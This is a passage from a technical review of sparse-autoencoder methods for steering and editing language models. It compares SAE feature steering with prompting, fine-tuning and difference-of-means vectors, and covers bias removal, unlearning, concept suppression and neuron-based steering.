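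The table can't be used to compare designs because the JumpReLU SAE comes only from Gemma and the TopK SAE only from Llama, so any difference could come from the SAE or the language model. Duan made one comparison within a single model, replacing the Llama SAEs with ones four times as wide. His statistics still predicted side effects, but screening became less reliable, and it improved stability instead of reducing the number of features changed. A screening rule may therefore need new tests for each dictionary, even when the model stays the same.

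### Comparing the gains

Across the 90 SAEs, selecting features by token confidence raised the average steering score by 0.19, from 0.149 to 0.339, while the best and worst designs differed by only 0.045 without selection. Even if the gain from selection is inflated, the choice of feature probably matters more for this score than the choice among these five designs. After selection, however, the gap between designs grew to 0.164. Design may matter more once the experimenter has found good features, or the small sets of selected features may have made the averages noisier.

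Other evidence suggests that design can still matter when features are selected well. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* follows up on Makelov and colleagues' test, which searches for the best features for each sentence. It reports that Gated SAEs beat ordinary ones throughout and that TopK SAEs mostly beat Gated ones. Matryoshka SAEs still led on RAVEL, where a trained mask also selects features separately for each SAE. The 90 SAEs included no Matryoshka SAEs and none with a penalty on overlapping directions, so we can't tell from them how much selection would help those designs.

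The gains from selection and design also concern different properties. Selection mostly improved how strongly a feature produces its concept, while the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on lower absorption and better separation of attributes. Stronger features are not necessarily more modular. When Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect, the effects grew but selectivity fell slightly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that features with many close neighbors need less steering strength to cross a threshold on a refusal test, and Duan found that such features had more side effects in GPT-2 Small. Selecting for strength could therefore favor features with more side effects.

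Feature selection and SAE design may also interact. Liu and colleagues' method adds a feature's close neighbors, but there are fewer of these when an SAE spreads its decoder directions apart, and adding them is less necessary when the SAE has less feature splitting.

A fair comparison would apply the same selection rules to several designs on one language model, with a fixed list of concepts. A concept with no usable feature would count as a failure, so that discarding difficult concepts couldn't raise a rule's score. It would also need to compare side effects at equal strength. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does part of this by comparing steering methods at the same overall change in the model's output probabilities.

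## Do SAE edits beat simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between SAEs. Someone who wants to change a model's behavior can also write a prompt, fine-tune the model, or build a steering vector directly from labeled examples. The simplest such vector is the difference of means, which is the average activation over texts that contain a concept minus the average over texts that don't.

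### Prompting won on AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on AxBench, whose steering score runs from 0 to 2. Their SAEs were JumpReLU models from Gemma Scope. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune the model by training a small number of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns one steering direction per concept.

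| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
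| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. The concepts tested came from the SAEs' own published labels, which should have favored the SAEs.

The difference of means beat the SAEs at all four layers, though only narrowly at some, and both were far behind prompting and fine-tuning. The gap between SAEs and the difference of means depends on the set-up. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues got 0.387 with SAEs without filtering the features, well above the 0.158 for the difference of means. Their strictest filter brought SAEs fairly close to LoRA, but SAEs still scored only about half as high as prompting.

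Because AxBench misses specific side effects, these results don't establish that prompting is more modular than SAE steering.

### The reply: better labels and better features

*Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, argues that AxBench undersold SAEs. The published labels came from a language model that described the texts activating each feature. The reply instead used tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and matched features to tags in four steps:

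1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active.
2. Treat the feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold. Score it with a version of F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The modified F1 weights errors as if every tag occurred on one post in a thousand, which gives false alarms a lot of weight. For a tag that really occurs on 5% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about 53 misses. The researchers expected posts to mention many topics that their writers hadn't tagged, and this weighting favors features that fire heavily on a post's main topic.

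They steered layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features and an L0 of 10 or 11. With tags from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, or three to four times the SAE scores in the table, but prompting still scored higher. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a published set of SAEs for that model.

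Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the gain, because SAEs with a higher L0 did about as well. Dropping the output score from step 3 made only a modest difference, which surprised the researchers because the remaining steps only measure detection. Some of the improvement came from which features the method picked, since those features steered better than random ones even with their original labels.

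*Steering LLMs?* also lists a separate steering strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept there. How the strength varies within a text may matter more. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, found that constant SAE steering often made a model repeat single words.

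### Who chooses the concept?

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it. The reply starts with a dictionary of 131,000 features and a forum's tags, and measures how well the best 50 matches work. AxBench is therefore closer to the situation of someone who has a particular concept in mind. If that concept isn't among the 50, the reply's scores don't apply to it, but a prompt or a difference of means can still be used.

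The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. The LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts at layers 20 and 31, while the new SAE scores came from simple tags such as "baseball" at layers 17 and 32. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags, so LoRA might have too if the researchers had retrained it on them.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the rater scores edits. A feature labeled "spain" led Gemma to write Spanish comments in code, and the rater gave the concept a 0. With an edit for "alcohol", Gemma correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then warned against drinking too much. That answer scored 1.5 out of 2 for the concept, which makes it a strong edit by AxBench's standard, but few users would want it. The researchers call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a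 product.

### Deleting features or deleting words

SAEs might be more useful for removing concepts, where prompts are less reliable. The best-known example is SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), the method that spurious correlation removal automates. SHIFT was tested on a classifier trained on layer 4 of Pythia-70M, using the biased set of male professors and female nurses described earlier. This classifier was right 63% of the time on balanced data, compared with 93% for one trained on balanced data.

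They then found the ReLU SAE features with the largest effect on the classifier, inspected them, and ablated 55 that looked irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, then to 93% after they retrained the classifier.

Other researchers later deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts and fitted a new classifier. The table compares their results with those from ablation. The worst group is whichever combination of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy.

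| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76% |
| Ablate only the 10 features at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Delete gendered words, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Deleting words did about as well as SHIFT and needed no SAE. The 10 embedding features in the second row account for most of the improvement, which helps explain why. At the embedding, before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, so ablating a gender feature there is close to deleting the gendered word.

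SHIFT has an advantage that this test couldn't measure, which is that someone reading through the features might discover a bias they didn't know about. Deleting words requires knowing about the bias in advance. A harder test would use a concept that a short list of words can't capture, such as sentiment in product reviews, and would include a simple baseline.

### What does it mean to remove a concept?

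Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. In 2024, researchers tried this with SAE features for biology in two small Gemma models. Setting the features to zero had little effect, so the researchers clamped them to negative values. Clamping a single feature could make the model fail some questions about dangerous biology, with few side effects outside biology. Covering more topics required clamping several features at once, which caused side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

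A model can also fail to produce something it still knows. In 2026, researchers ablated a single feature for French in Gemma 3, a later family of open models from Google. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it. That result is plausible if the feature mainly tells later layers which language to write in. The meaning of a French sentence could reach those layers through other features, or through the reconstruction error. Whether the edit "removed French" depends on the test:

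| Meaning of "removed" | Test | Result for the French feature |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't produce it | ask for an answer in French | removed |
| The model can't use it | ask in English about a French text | not removed |
| Nobody can recover it | switch off the edit | not removed |

No SAE edit of this kind can pass the last test, because it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. That may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers no protection once other people have the weights.

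Methods that change a model's weights often fail to remove knowledge too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So the earlier comparison, in which SAEs had side effects at least as large as a rival method's, was between two ways of suppressing answers, and doesn't show that either one erased any knowledge.

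### Suppressing concepts in features and in raw activations

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues report a clearer advantage for SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (EACL, 2026). They suppressed one concept at a time in Gemma-2-2B by changing either features of JumpReLU SAEs or individual entries of the model's activation vector. The concepts came from five datasets covering parts of speech, news topics, emotions, encyclopedia categories and types of name. Their main score is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others.

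Full masking sets the most active features for a concept to zero. The researchers' own method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), is gentler. It estimates the probability that a feature's current value came from the target concept and shrinks the value by that proportion:

new value = (1 − probability of the target concept) × old value

For example, suppose a feature has the value 10, and this value is three times as common with the target concept as with all other concepts combined. The probability of the target concept given this value is 0.75, so APP reduces the value to 2.5. APP does not change a value that is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the feature's average for the target concept.

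The table gives the main score for the SAE with 65,000 features and an L0 of 93.

| Dataset | APP, raw activations | APP, SAE | Full masking, raw activations | Full masking, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.224 | 0.302 | 0.115 | 0 |
| News topics | 0.347 | 0.601 | 0.096 | 0.602 |
| Emotions | 0.051 | 0.231 | 0.038 | 0.120 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.113 | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.275 |
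| Types of name | 0.079 | 0.507 | 0.134 | 0.382 |

Across four SAEs, five datasets and two scores (accuracy and the model's confidence), editing SAE features with APP beat editing raw activations in 38 of 40 comparisons. With AURA, which shrinks each feature by a fixed factor based on how well it detects the concept, SAEs won all 40. With full masking, they won only 19. They won 22 and 29 with two other partial methods, by a count of the published scores. Those two methods use only the feature's values on the target concept, while APP and AURA also take the other concepts into account. Much of the benefit of SAEs therefore depends on how the experimenter edits the features, and little of it appeared with plain ablation, the edit used in most SAE benchmarks.

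APP also did the least damage to the model's general predictions. With the SAE in the table, APP raised perplexity by between 0.08 and 0.34, compared with 1.7 to 5.5 for full masking. Wider SAEs generally gave more precise suppression. The same trends appeared in a DeepSeek-R1 model.

Individual entries of the activation vector are a weak baseline, though. They have no special status in the residual stream, as explained in the first section, so there is little reason to expect any of them to match a concept. A probe's direction or a difference of means would be a stronger baseline, but this study includes neither.

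Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how well a feature's values separate different concepts. This separability correlated at 0.77 with the average score of the partial methods. But the correlation pools SAEs with raw activations, and SAEs were higher on both measures, so it could arise even if separability didn't predict the score among SAEs alone. The result therefore may not contradict Mueller and colleagues' finding that features can look separate without being selective.

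AxBench, the reply to it and this study all tested JumpReLU SAEs, while SHIFT used ReLU SAEs. We can't tell from these results whether another design, such as a Matryoshka SAE, would come closer to matching the performance of prompting or suppress a concept more cleanly.

### Steering with the model's own neurons

Each neuron in a feedforward layer adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, much as an SAE feature adds its value times its decoder direction. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, so it already has about 459,000 of these directions, several times as many as most published SAEs have.

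Shone and Dunlap tested these vectors for steering in open-weight models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and the words that each neuron's output promotes. Steering with these neurons required no dictionary or labeled examples and worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labels.

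If that holds up, an SAE needs to do more than produce a concept on demand to be worth training. The result covers how well neurons steer, but not how many unrelated concepts they change. In Part 1 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Steering with its vector would presumably promote the name regardless of which John the experimenter meant.

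Neurons seem less convenient for removal. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. Finding these neurons may be manageable, because few neurons matter at any one time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

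### Using an SAE to clean up a simpler vector

Simple vectors also have side effects. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a vector for happiness that could make a model comply with harmful requests, and one for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse. A vector computed as the difference of means between two sets of texts includes everything that differs between them, intended or not.

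They used an SAE to decompose such steering vectors. For each activation from an unsafe response, they found the most similar activation from a batch of safe responses and subtracted it. They then trained a small BatchTopK SAE on these differences, so its decoder directions are candidate parts of the steering vector. To interpret a part, they steered the model with it and had a language model describe how the answers changed.

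The vector for unsafe behavior contained parts related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. This approach keeps the difference of means as the edit and uses the SAE only to correct it. The SAE is specific to the two sets of texts, so a vector for another behavior would need a new SAE.
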